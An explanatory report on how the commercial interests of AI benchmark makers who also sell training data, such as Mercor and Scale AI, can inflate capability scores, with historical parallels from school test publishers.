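# Commercial interests of benchmark makers and the integrity of AI capability measurement

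## Who makes AI benchmarks, and how do they earn their money?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Several companies that write well-known benchmarks also sell training material to the developers of those models. That material may serve as practice for the seller's own benchmark, and the developers it ranks may be its main customers. Mercor, a San Francisco company that publishes a family of benchmarks called APEX, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of that came from makers of large AI models, according to financial documents cited in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*.

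This double role gives readers a reason to ask who built a test and who pays its makers, though it does not by itself make a score wrong.

### The parts of a benchmark

Contrary Research, which writes company analyses for investors, reports that the first version of APEX (the AI Productivity Index) has 200 tasks from investment banking, management consulting, law and medicine, each of which would take a professional between one and eight hours. Mercor developed the tasks with about 100 experts. Testing specialists call the ability a test is meant to measure its construct. APEX's construct is roughly competence at professional work, and the 200 tasks are a small sample of that work, so a model could improve on them without getting much better at the work as a whole.

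The makers then have to decide what counts as success. A mathematics problem has a reference answer, and a short program can compare the model's answer with it. A program can also run code the model wrote and check whether it behaves correctly. A program that checks whether a model has solved a task is called a verifier.

Legal memos and diagnoses are harder to grade, since two good answers may hardly share a sentence. For these tasks, experts write a rubric in advance, which lists the criteria a grader applies to each answer. APEX started with an average of 29 criteria per task. The grader is often another AI model. In *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, an October 2026 interview on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, a researcher at the data company Scale AI compared such a grader to a teaching assistant who marks history papers using the professor's guide. The assistant doesn't need to be especially clever,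 because the professor has already written the knowledge down.

Newer benchmarks test agents, which are AI systems that use tools to work through many steps. An agent benchmark needs a simulated workplace as well as tasks and a way to grade them. Mercor released one, APEX-Agents, in January 2026. Contrary Research reports that every frontier model Mercor tested at the time completed less than 25% of the tasks on a single attempt, a measure called Pass@1, and that the best agents reached 40% with up to eight attempts. By late 2026 the top model on the APEX-Agents leaderboard, a published ranking of models by score, stood at 84.2%, according to Mercor's *Frontier data for frontier AI*. A benchmark maker's other income is relevant to judging whether ability rose as much as the score did.

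A model can also score well because its training data included the test questions or answers, a problem researchers call contamination. The usual defence is a held-out set, meaning questions that the maker keeps from developers. When Scale AI launched its SEAL leaderboards in May 2024, it kept all the questions private. But testing a commercial model means sending the questions to its developer's servers. Scale AI's *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) therefore sets out a rule that, by default, a model could enter a ranking only the first time its developer had any model tested on those questions. Scale reserved the right to make exceptions for major launches and to show those models greyed out, with a warning.

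### What data vendors sell

Data vendors sell training material to AI developers. Developers use most of it in post-training, the later stage of building a model, when they tune the model on examples, ratings or scored tasks.

The simplest product is a complete answer to a prompt, written by an expert such as a physician or lawyer for a model to imitate. AfterQuery, a startup founded in 2025, adds the step-by-step reasoning behind each answer, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI training data startup AfterQuery nabs $30M investment* (2026). Vendors also sell preference rankings, in which experts compare several of a model's answers to one prompt. Developers use these rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer.

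Vendors also sell rubrics, sets of expert criteria that an automatic grader can apply repeatedly during training, rewarding the model for each one it meets. A training environment combines a simulated setting, tasks, tools and automatic scoring so that a model can practise whole jobs. Contrary Research gives the example of a help desk with tickets, customer histories and a knowledge base, where automatic graders score the agent on accuracy, response time and compliance with policy. The Scale researcher in the 钛媒体 interview said that vendors had quickly collected the rubrics that were easy to get, and that many laboratories now wanted environments.

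A training environment and an agent benchmark have nearly the same parts. Mercor says it makes environments by creating a realistic world full of data, adding the tools and applications an agent needs, and writing tasks and verifiers. The main difference is that developers train on the environment but are never supposed to train on the benchmark. A company that has hired the experts and built the software for one product is therefore well placed to make the other.

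### Who pays the makers

Data vendors are only one group of benchmark makers. Universities build benchmarks with research grants and staff time. For example, a centre at the University of California, Berkeley, worked with more than 300 industry experts to build Agents' Last Exam, which covers 55 non-physical occupations. Nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety depend largely on donations and grants. Governments pay for testing out of taxes, as Britain does with its AI Security Institute.

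AI laboratories also make benchmarks, and pay for them with money they earn or raise as model developers. OpenAI's GDPval is a prominent example. Spencer M. and Carlos G. describe it in *How AfterQuery Helped NVIDIA Hill-Climb GDPval* as 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, of which OpenAI has released 220. OpenAI's own models are among those tested on it. Laboratories also sometimes pay outsiders to build benchmarks.

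Leaderboard companies make money from rankings and related services. Artificial Analysis, for instance, sells research and data to businesses and runs its own version of GDPval on the released tasks. Three frontier models compare pairs of finished documents without being shown who made them. The company converts the results into ratings on a chess-style scale, with human expert work fixed at 1,000. This test now has more weight than any other in the company's overall index of models.

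These groups sometimes make benchmarks together. For example, the data vendor Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety jointly made Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

### Five data vendors

Figures for the data vendors need care because the companies are private and choose what to disclose. Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, its co-founder Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that its annualized revenue had passed $2 billion in June. An annualized figure is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which would put June's revenue at about $170 million. The $614 million in revenue for the whole first half of the year is the better guide to what customers had paid. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*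 (茄子, 2026), which draws on the same documents, reports that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to the contractors who do the work.

Surge AI grew for years without outside investors. Sacra's *Surge AI* estimates its annualized revenue for 2024 at $1.2 billion, and Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, puts its 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion. The company's reported valuations come from fundraising talks. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing Reuters, reported that in July 2025 the company was seeking a valuation of $15 billion.

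AfterQuery's valuation went from $300 million to $3.2 billion in five months. Two unnamed people gave Forbes the higher figure, according to 智东西's *两个00后给英伟达供数据，估值215亿* (2026), and the company declined to comment. 新浪财经's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026) gives $29 billion as Scale AI's latest confirmed valuation in December 2026, but that figure comes from the price Meta paid in June 2025. Datacurve, which specialises in programming data, is much smaller than the other four.

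| Company | Benchmarks published | Products sold | Known customers | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | SEAL leaderboards; Humanity's Last Exam (with the Center for AI Safety); SWE-Bench Pro | Expert data, evaluation software, custom AI applications | Meta, EY, Mayo Clinic, US Department of Defense | $29 billion valuation (June 2025), per 新浪财经; about $870 million revenue in 2024, per Contrary Research |
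| Mercor | APEX, APEX-Agents, APEX-SWE, ACE | Expert data, rubrics, training environments, custom benchmarks | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab | $20 billion valuation (November 2026), per Foody; $614 million revenue in the first half of 2026, per The Information |
| Surge AI | Hemingway-bench, EnterpriseBench | Expert answers, preference rankings, rubrics, training environments | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI | About $1.2 billion annualized revenue in 2024, per Sacra |
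| Datacurve | — | Programming data from software engineers | — | $15 million raised in October 2025 |
| AfterQuery | FinanceQA, VADER | Expert answers, evaluation suites, training environments | Nvidia, Thinking Machines Lab, Legora, some Chinese laboratories | $3.2 billion valuation (September 2026), per 智东西; over $100 million recurring revenue in April 2026, per SiliconANGLE |

*A dash marks an entry without confirmed information.*

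### Why a vendor publishes benchmarks

A low benchmark score is evidence that models still lack some ability, and data vendors sell ways to fix that. Contrary Research describes a "strategic flywheel" in which APEX exposes gaps in what models can do, and those gaps create demand for Mercor's experts. It sees this as one of the company's strengths. Foody describes a similar playbook already visible across the industry, in which a company builds public evaluations, post-trains a model to cut costs and then trains models for its customers.

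The Scale researcher was more ambivalent, describing a benchmark as a scientific measure of the gap between what a model does and what people want from it. But the researcher also said that the data that improves a model is closely tied to how a leaderboard grades, and that a vendor that mass-produces material resembling the test only helps models score higher. The researcher said it is hard to find a balance.

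Benchmarks also serve as samples of a vendor's work. A laboratory that wants to buy rubrics can judge from the published ones how carefully the company's experts write. Publishing benchmarks also builds a vendor's reputation. Scale introduced the SEAL leaderboards as the work of a "third-party model evaluator trusted by leading AI labs", and offered customers a new evaluation product in the same announcement. Recruiting is probably another motive, since widely discussed research helps a company attract researchers and expert contractors. Mercor advertises its research and engineering jobs just below the leaderboards on its page.

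The vendors have a reasonable case for doing this work. Good tasks need experienced professionals, who are expensive, and the vendors already work with them. Scale said it had funded SEAL itself, and it planned to have trusted outside organisations help review its work. Its announcement included an endorsement from Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who argued that AI companies have an incentive to game leaderboards and that organisations such as Scale should therefore test those companies' models on private questions.

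Businesses and investors rely on benchmark results. Businesses use them to choose a model, though Mercor's other chief executive, Adarsh Hiremath, warns that a model can do well on a public benchmark and still fail on a particular firm's systems and policies. Mercor sells custom benchmarks to address that problem. Contrary Research bases part of its investment case for Mercor on the company's own benchmark, APEX, citing the best early score, 64.2%, as a sign that no model was ready for autonomous professional work.

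The leading laboratories also use test results to judge whether a model has reached certain dangerous capabilities, which require stronger safeguards under the laboratories' published frameworks. A test that understates an ability could lead a laboratory to release a model with too little protection. The European Union's AI Act also lists benchmark results among the criteria for deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk.

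### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta, which develops its own AI models, paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which led to a dispute in the industry about the vendor's neutrality. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run a new "superintelligence" unit at Meta. The shares carry no votes, according to Sina Finance (新浪财经), but in December 2026 Wang was still chairman of Scale while serving as Meta's chief AI officer.

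OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, first signalled that the company would keep working with Scale. Days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out the work, Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of its data, and that the wind-down had begun before the deal because OpenAI needed more specialised expertise. So the deal can't fully explain OpenAI's departure. Reuters quoted unnamed sources as saying that Google also planned to leave. Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, replied that Meta had "no preferential access" and would get the same support as other customers, Bloomberg Law reported in *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025).

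Scale's competitors gained quickly. Mercor's annualized revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to more than $450 million that September, and SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that customers leaving Scale were part of the reason. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Scale has since turned towards building AI applications for large organisations, a business on course to overtake its data sales by early 2028. Scale still sells data, and *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026), relaying Business Insider, lists OpenAI and Google among the laboratories its data team serves. If that is right, customers' break with Scale was less complete than the 2025 reports implied.

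Metz reported that Meta's rivals feared it would learn their plans, because a data vendor sees what its customers order, and the orders can reveal what a laboratory is trying to teach its next model. Scale was also running public leaderboards on which Meta's models competed with those of OpenAI and Google, but Metz's and Contrary Research's accounts don't mention the fairness of those rankings. Customers who feared a leak could easily buy their data elsewhere, but they had no comparable way to avoid a ranking they distrusted, because Scale could go on testing any publicly available model.

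## How can a maker's commercial interest change a score?

A benchmark maker's business can affect scores in at least six ways. Some require bad faith, such as an employee deliberately giving test questions to a customer, but others can occur even when everyone is honest, so a ban on cheating wouldn't stop them. Branford and Kraft (2026) similarly argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that ordinary practices in AI evaluation, each of which a researcher could defend, can add up to harm "even without explicit wrongdoing".

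### Test questions reach a customer

A vendor may keep a private test set while also supplying training tasks to AI laboratories. If a test question ends up among those tasks, the laboratory may train on it without knowing, which contaminates the benchmark. A near-copy, such as the same legal problem with new names, has much the same effect and is harder to find by searching for matching text.

People can pass on questions through carelessness as well as in bad faith. For instance, an expert who writes for both projects might submit similar tasks to each.

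An outsider can test for a leak by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty, because a model that has learned the old ones will do worse on the new ones. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) cites several studies in which scores fell significantly on altered versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An outsider can also hide part of a test item and ask the model to fill it in. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 could infer hidden answers in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, in 57% of cases, well above chance. Such checks can suggest that a model has seen the questions, but they can't show who supplied them. GSM8K and MMLU were both public, so models could have seen them without a vendor leaking them.

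### The same experts write the training data

The training data a benchmark maker sells can raise scores on its benchmark even if no question leaks. The maker already has a specification that describes what a realistic task looks like and what the rubrics should reward. When a customer orders training data for the same profession, the cheapest way to produce it is to reuse the benchmark's experts and specification. The customer's model then trains on tasks in the benchmark's format and learns what the rubrics tend to reward, such as stating assumptions or ending a memo with a recommendation.

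This can happen without bad faith. The customer wants realistic practice, and some of the improvement is probably real. But the score can rise more than the ability does, because part of what the model learns helps only on tests written in this way. Branford and Kraft describe a related problem with SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks. Developers are widely assumed to choose training examples that closely resemble the test, which Branford and Kraft say has effects similar to memorisation.

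If a vendor's customers improve much more on the vendor's own benchmark than on another maker's test of the same construct, while other developers improve about equally on both, the shared specification is a likely cause. To make this comparison, outsiders need to know who the customers are and what they bought, which vendors rarely publish in full.

### The same people train and grade

Experts who write answers for a model to imitate also teach it their tastes in length, structure and tone. If they later grade models, they may prefer answers that resemble their own. Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent this, because the graders are responding to style. Bansal and Maini point out that this bias can be subconscious, with everyone acting in good faith.

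A rubric only partly solves the problem, since the experts' tastes can also influence which criteria they list. If the maker publishes the models' answers, an outsider can have an independent panel regrade them. If customers' models drop relative to other models under the new panel, they probably benefited from familiar graders.

### The maker chooses what to measure

A vendor of training data has reason to build benchmarks in fields where models do badly and where it has experts available. This is honest and often useful, because people want to know what models can't do. But accurate scores can still give a misleading picture of models' abilities if nobody measures the abilities for which there is no training data to sell. An outsider can check for this gap by comparing the subjects of a vendor's benchmarks with its product list.

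Makers also choose individual questions, and they often keep the ones that current models fail. In an extreme example from Wohnig and colleagues, models A and B are equally capable, and each solves half of a large pool of tasks. If the maker keeps only tasks that A solves and B fails, A will look far better than B. Wohnig and colleagues criticise Humanity's Last Exam because its organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. They argue that this unfairly penalises those five and gives any new model an artificial advantage.

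Filtering of this kind also guarantees a low score at launch. A model's answers vary between attempts, so it may fail a question once and get it right the next time. If it has a 10% chance of answering each remaining question correctly, it will score about 10% on a second attempt without having improved. The early rise on a filtered benchmark may therefore overstate progress, which suits a company that wants to show a large gap and rapid improvement. Nonprofit and academic makers also filter questions, usually to keep a test difficult, so filtering isn't evidence of a commercial motive.

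### The maker chooses which models to test, and how often

If a benchmark maker tests a customer's model on release day and a competitor's model a month later, the customer's model may lead the ranking for that month even though both scores are correct. Leaving out a competitor's model to please a customer would be bad faith, but a delay might be innocent, since customers already have contacts at the benchmark maker and can easily give it early access to their models.

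Repeated testing can also raise a score. Results vary a little between runs and between versions of a model, so a developer who submits several versions and publishes the best one benefits from luck. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) approximates the expected best score from N attempts as μ + σ√(2 ln N), where μ is the average score and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. The formula works best when N is large. For ten attempts with normally distributed scores, the expected best score is actually about 1.5σ above the average. If σ is two points, the best of ten equally good versions will score about three points too high.

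A complete log of test runs, including unpublished ones, would show whether a benchmark maker favors its customers' models. Without one, outsiders can at least compare each model's release date with the date it joined the leaderboard to see whether customers' models appear sooner.

### The maker fears losing a customer

A vendor that earns most of its revenue from the companies it ranks, as Mercor does, might act in bad faith by holding back a customer's poor result or by changing the test settings until the result improves.

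Honest staff can also introduce a bias. They might recheck a surprisingly low score for a large customer because they expect a complaint, but accept a surprisingly high one. Each correction is valid, but the remaining mistakes will mostly favour the customer. A public list of corrections would help outsiders notice this, since most of the changes would raise customers' scores.

The pressure partly cancels out when competing laboratories all buy from the same vendor, because favouring one harms the others. Developers that buy nothing from the vendor don't have this protection. Bansal and Maini worry that smaller developers in particular could be at a disadvantage, and they propose that evaluators declare their financial interests.

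Most of these checks depend on customer lists, test logs or model answers that only the maker has. Wohnig and colleagues note that only the owner of a private benchmark controls who can use it, when the tasks change and how it is scored. Secrecy protects the questions from developers but also makes the maker's conduct harder to check.

### An experiment with two simulated vendors

Bansal and Maini tested whether overlap between trainers and graders could change a ranking even if nothing leaked. They simulated two companies, Alpha and Beta, that each sold training answers and ran a leaderboard. OpenAI's GPT-4o stood in for Alpha's experts, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood in for Beta's. The two models had almost the same rating on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from anonymous models, so the researchers treated the two groups of experts as equally competent.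 They also assumed that neither company gave its customers test questions, templates or the answer styles used for its leaderboard.

GPT-4o and Claude answered the same 10,000 instructions. The researchers then trained two copies of an open model from Mistral, Model A on GPT-4o's answers and Model B on Claude's. Models A and B answered 805 test queries from a separate dataset, and GPT-4o and Claude each chose the better answer to every query.

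| Judge | Preferred Model A (trained on GPT-4o's answers) | Preferred Model B (trained on Claude's answers) | Elo rating of A | Elo rating of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) | 1003 | 996 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) | 959 | 1040 |

*Each judge's choices add up to 803, so two of the 805 comparisons are missing from each row.*

Elo is a rating system from chess. After each comparison the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. The share of comparisons a model should win against another depends only on the difference between their ratings. If it leads by D points, that share is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). Equal ratings mean 50%, a lead of 100 points means 64%, and a lead of 400 points means about 91%.

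With GPT-4o as the judge, Model A led by 7 points. With Claude as the judge, Model B led by 81, which corresponds to winning about 61% of comparisons. Changing the judge moved each model's rating by 44 points. Bansal and Maini observe that people publicly celebrate leads of only 5 to 20 points on Chatbot Arena. Dave and colleagues cite simulations by Singh and colleagues in which a developer could gain a similar amount on that leaderboard, roughly 50 points, by testing 20 versions of a model and keeping the best.

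#### Could the results be chance?

Bansal and Maini don't report margins of error, but the counts are enough to calculate them. If two models are equally good, one model's win rate over 803 comparisons has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 803), or about 1.8 percentage points. About 95% of such experiments would give a win rate between 46.5% and 53.5%.

GPT-4o's 50.7% is well within that range. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 70% of the time, so the result is indistinguishable from an even split. Claude's 60.9% is more than six standard errors above 50%, and chance would produce a gap that large about once in a billion experiments.

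The two judges disagreed. Model A's share was 11.6 percentage points higher with GPT-4o than with Claude, about 4.7 standard errors if their choices were independent. The experiment had no neutral third judge, so it can't show which judge was biased. The models may have been equally good, with all the bias on Claude's side. But if Model B was better, a fair judge would have chosen it more often, and GPT-4o's even split would be a sign of favouritism.

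Bansal and Maini also calculate a "self-bias" for each judge, which is the number of extra votes a model received from its own company's judge divided by all the votes it received from both judges. This gives 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, and they suggest that the difference may reflect how the two judges work. But the number of extra votes is 93 in both cases, and must be equal because each judge made 803 choices between the same two models. The percentages differ only because the model from Claude's company received more votes overall.

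#### How far does the experiment apply to real vendors?

The main limitation is that language models were used in place of human experts. Bansal and Maini cite earlier work by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, which found that language models recognise and favour their own writing. Models A and B had probably learned some of their teachers' style, so this self-preference may explain the whole effect.

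The simulation probably exaggerates the bias, because each simulated company had, in effect, a single expert who wrote all the training answers and did all the grading, while a real vendor employs many experts with different tastes. On the other hand, a real vendor might reuse task formats and rubrics, which the researchers deliberately ruled out. They also trained only one base model, so the size of the effect may differ in others. Bansal and Maini say they don't see this effect in Scale AI's SEAL rankings.

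The experiment is more directly relevant to benchmarks that use AI models as graders. If a developer trains a model on answers written by one of those graders, self-preference could unfairly raise that model's score.

### Economic models of the incentives

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses a simple economic model to explain why private makers may spend too little on validity, or how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. A maker can improve validity by spending on experts, task design, contamination checks and updates. Many people benefit from a valid benchmark, but the maker earns only a fraction (α) of that benefit.

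In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, this fraction, α, determines when the maker stops investing. If α is a quarter, the maker will stop once another dollar of spending creates four dollars of benefit for society, since it receives only one of them. Society would be better off if the maker continued until another dollar created just one dollar of benefit. This is the standard economic argument about public goods, and the result follows almost directly from the assumption that α is less than one. Esposito is also chief economist at micro1, which sells expert data, so the paper's emphasis on scarce expert judgment supports that company's business.

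A maker that sells training data can earn more from a good benchmark than a maker that doesn't, because a low score on a credible test brings in customers. This raises α and helps explain why vendors pay for difficult, realistic tasks that a university might not be able to afford. But vendors don't profit from every kind of validity. A vendor gains little from an audit showing that its customers' improvements are partly score inflation, and it could lose sales.

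Dave and colleagues study the wider market with a computer simulation. Six AI developers, an evaluator, funders, a regulator, the media and 51 groups of consumers interact over 40 rounds. Each developer's model has some level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work. Every benchmark gives each ability a weight, and a model's score is the weighted total plus random noise. Consumers care about the same abilities but weigh them differently. Language models make the decisions for developers, funders and the regulator in some runs, and fixed rules do in others.

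Developers can't see a benchmark's exact weights, but they can estimate them from the scores they receive. They then invest in the abilities that seem to be rewarded, and funders give more money to high scorers. The researchers measure the gap between a model's score and how well it satisfies the consumers whose needs most closely match the benchmark. A gap appears when two conditions hold:

- The benchmark rewards a different mix of abilities from the one consumers need.
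- Developers find that working on the benchmark raises scores faster than working on what consumers need.

No developer has to set out to game the test.

The researchers then compared a market where all benchmarks were public with one where all were private. In the runs with language models, privacy narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened it on the other three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap widened because the private questions rewarded a slightly different mix of abilities. The clinical benchmark, for example, mainly tested knowledge, but developers' models had by then become stronger at reasoning. Its private version gave reasoning more weight and knowledge less, so scores rose although the models were no more useful to clinical users. The researchers set these weights by hand and present the finding as a hypothesis to test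 on real leaderboards.

A smaller experiment in the same paper turns the evaluator into a business that charges developers for each submission, lets them keep their best score and gives them early information about how new benchmarks award points. The average gap widened slightly in both runs with language models, but two runs are very weak evidence. The effect on market concentration was even less clear, since concentration rose when fixed rules made the decisions and fell when language models did.

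The simulation leaves out companies that sell training data. Adding one would probably lead developers to optimise more for the benchmark, because they could buy data from the company that wrote the test instead of working out from their scores what it rewards. The vendor would earn money both from low scores at launch, which create demand for its data, and from rising scores later, which help to show that the data works. Neither source of income depends directly on whether the models have become more useful.

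The most profitable benchmark for such a company is therefore one that is hard at first and easy to improve on with the right data. A very good benchmark can fit that description if it tests a real skill that models can learn, but so can a narrow benchmark whose format models quickly pick up. For a time, the company's sales could look the same in both cases.

Customers can limit this problem. A laboratory that cares about real ability will run its own tests and stop buying data that raises only its score on the vendor's benchmark. This check is weaker when the laboratory mainly wants a high score to show buyers or investors. *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation* (Chan, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, is about the connection between benchmarks and funding.

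Data vendors also have a reason to replace a benchmark once models have nearly solved it, because it no longer reveals a weakness that they can sell data to fix. Replacing it can benefit everyone, since a test becomes less informative as scores approach the maximum. But the vendor may design the new benchmark around a weakness that it is already preparing to sell data to fix.

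## What happened when test publishers also sold test preparation?

School publishers sold both tests and preparation for them decades before AI companies faced the same conflict. In some cases, pupils saw exam material in class before the exam, or studied from books written by people who also wrote exams. Researchers have measured the effect of preparation well for only one of these tests, the SAT, which American students take for university entrance, and found it much smaller than preparation companies claimed.

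### Practice books for achievement tests

In the 1980s, American schools were under growing pressure to show good results on standardized achievement tests, which gave teachers a reason to prepare pupils for the test itself. One of these tests was the California Achievement Test. According to Education Week (1999), its publisher began by sending postcards to 25 large school districts and got its first order, for 20,000 tests, from Kansas City nearly a year later. By 1999 the company was CTB/McGraw-Hill, the testing division of the McGraw-Hill publishing group.

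McGraw-Hill has also sold practice material for the same test. Its catalogue page *Scoring High on the California Achievement Tests (CAT) 2007* offers a series for grades 1 to 8 with a complete practice test and tips. The page doesn't show who owned the *Scoring High* series in the 1980s or how closely the series' questions matched those on the real test.

William Mehrens, a testing specialist at Michigan State University, and a colleague, Kaminski, examined materials of this kind in "Methods for Improving Standardized Test Scores: Fruitful, Fruitless or Fraudulent?" (1989). They arranged ways of preparing pupils on a scale, which Mehrens (1989), in *Preparing Students To Take Standardized Achievement Tests*, summarises:

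1. Teaching the district's objectives without looking at what standardized tests measure.
2. Teaching test-taking skills.
3. Teaching objectives that may come from looking at a variety of standardized tests.
4. Teaching objectives that specifically match the test the pupils will take.
5. Teaching those matched objectives in the same format as the test questions.
6. Practising on a published parallel form, which is another version of the same test.
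7. Practising on the test itself.

Mehrens and Kaminski considered point 1 always ethical, point 2 usually ethical, and points 6 and 7 never ethical. They placed the line somewhere between points 3 and 5, depending on what people want to conclude from the scores.

A test covers only a sample of what pupils should know. Parents who want to know how well their children will do at another school next year need a score that represents the whole subject. If teachers cover only the sampled objectives, the score no longer does that, even if no pupil sees a question in advance. Mehrens therefore put the line between points 3 and 4 for most uses of a score.

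This standard is much stricter than a ban on leaks. A workbook written for one named test would probably fall at point 4 or 5, because buyers want it to match the test. Training data that follows a benchmark's specification and format would fall at point 5, even if every task in it were new.

But some preparation makes scores more accurate. Pupils who know the material can still lose marks if they don't understand how the test works, so Mehrens supported spending a little time on test-taking skills. Similarly, an AI agent might fail a task only because it has never used the benchmark's tools. If its score rose after some practice with them, the increase would partly correct an earlier underestimate.

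### Pearson's reading passages in New York

The British education company Pearson had a $32 million contract to produce New York's state tests, according to WNYC's *Pearson Says Its Tests Are 'Valid and Reliable'*. Pearson also sold reading textbooks to some of the state's schools.

In April 2013 teachers reported that the English exams for grades 6 and 8 included passages from Pearson's own teaching materials. One eighth-grade teacher recognised a passage on why leaves change colour, having taught it the week before. According to another report, a sixth-grade passage closely resembled a story in Pearson's *Reading Street* textbook. The campaign blog NYC Public School Parents (2013) published these accounts in a letter from a parent, Cynthia Wachtell, who asked the state to disqualify the questions on both passages.

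Pearson told the New York Post that the overlap was "unintentional". In the article as quoted by Ravitch, a critic of Pearson, a spokesperson said the staff who worked on the state tests did not write curriculum for other parts of the company.

Steven Katz, the state's director of assessment, defended the exam in a reply to Wachtell. He said the tests used "authentic" texts, meaning previously published works, so it was not surprising that some pupils had read them. He added that these pupils had not seen the exam questions, and that the same thing might happen again.

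Wachtell answered that the pupils had also discussed the passages in class, answered questions about them and had help with difficult words, in some cases only days before the exam. The Fordham Institute's *Pearson crosses line* adds that reading tests partly measure what pupils already know about a subject. A lesson on a passage can supply that knowledge, so new questions don't fully remove the advantage.

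Fordham, an education think tank, also worried that a principal who learned that Pearson's books contained exam passages would have a strong reason to buy them, whether or not the books were any good. This incentive would exist even if the overlap was accidental.

There is some evidence that the overlaps were accidental. NYC Public School Parents also mentions a teacher's report that a passage in the fifth-grade exam came from a review book by a rival publisher, Curriculum Associates. If publishers all choose from the same magazines and children's books, they will sometimes pick the same passages. Three reported overlaps are too few to show whether Pearson's books matched its exams unusually often.

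The separation between Pearson's teams may have made accidental overlap harder to prevent. Employees who never see the company's textbooks can't copy from them on purpose, but they also can't notice when a test passage already appears in one. Someone has to compare the tests with the textbooks, such as an outside reviewer who writes neither.

The effect on scores was measurable in principle. If pupils who had used the Pearson books did unusually well on questions about the shared passages, but not on the rest of the exam, the books had probably helped them. Regional centres held results for every question, according to the New York State Education Department's *3-8 Testing Program Questions and Answers*, but neither Katz nor the critics offered such a comparison in these exchanges. It is therefore plausible that the books gave pupils an advantage, but Fordham's claim that it was "enormous"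 is unproven.

The state sometimes discarded questions. In 2012 it decided not to count one about a widely mocked story of a talking pineapple. Katz did not offer in the letter to discard questions about the 2013 passages. The department later said in its guidance that scores would not mean the same for everyone if some pupils had practised on the test questions, but it continued to defend the use of authentic passages.

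By 2017 another company, Questar Assessment, was developing the state's English tests. Nothing in the record links that change to the passages.

In a separate investigation, New York's attorney general said that Pearson's charitable foundation had developed lucrative course materials for the for-profit company and had paid for school officials to attend overseas conferences where Pearson sales staff were present. The foundation agreed to pay $7.7 million and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Chalkbeat's *Pearson's nonprofit arm agrees to pay $7.7 million to settle investigation* (2013).

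### Paid seminars in England

In England, exam boards compete to supply schools with GCSEs, usually taken at 16, and A-levels, usually taken at 18. The boards also ran seminars for teachers, which cost between £120 and £230 a day, according to Channel 4 News' *Examiners suspended for 'tipping off' teachers*.

In December 2011 the Daily Telegraph published extracts from 13 seminars that its undercover reporters had recorded. The seminars were run by the exam boards AQA, Edexcel, OCR and WJEC, the Welsh board. The newspaper reported that examiners "routinely" told teachers about future questions and the words that would win marks. According to Huffington Post UK's *Exam Cheating*, the examiners told a parliamentary committee that the newspaper had misrepresented them, and one said it had edited the footage.

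The exams regulator, Ofqual, obtained 52 hours of recordings and began by reviewing transcripts of short excerpts. Ofqual's *Awarding Organisation Seminars for Teachers* (2011) concluded that some of the evidence supported the allegations, but most of the material reviewed by then showed no unacceptable practice.

Ofqual found one compromised exam. The presenter at a WJEC seminar on a computing GCSE had told teachers which topics the exam would cover. Ofqual ordered WJEC to withdraw the paper, which about 450 candidates were due to sit, and to postpone the exam. WJEC suspended two examiners and Edexcel suspended one while the boards investigated.

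It's hard to estimate from this how common the problem was. The boards ran nearly 4,000 events for teachers in 2011, and the Telegraph had chosen its 13 partly on tips, so it was more likely to find misconduct than a random sample would have been. Ofqual's own spot checks were likely to understate the problem. Its inspectors had found the seminars well run, but the regulator admitted that this was "not surprising" when inspectors were in the room.

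#### The line between guidance and disclosure

Teachers need to know what an exam expects of their pupils, so Ofqual had to distinguish useful guidance from an unfair advantage. Its *Regulating Awarding Organisation Training Events for Teachers* (2012) defines confidential information as anything someone knows before the exam that would give a candidate who also knew it an unfair advantage or a score that doesn't properly reflect their ability.

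Ofqual gives the example of a history exam with questions on six topics, which the board chooses from a published list of 12. The board's choice is confidential because a teacher who knew it could skip the other six topics. For a benchmark, the equivalent secret might be which industries or types of task the private questions cover, even if a vendor never reveals the questions.

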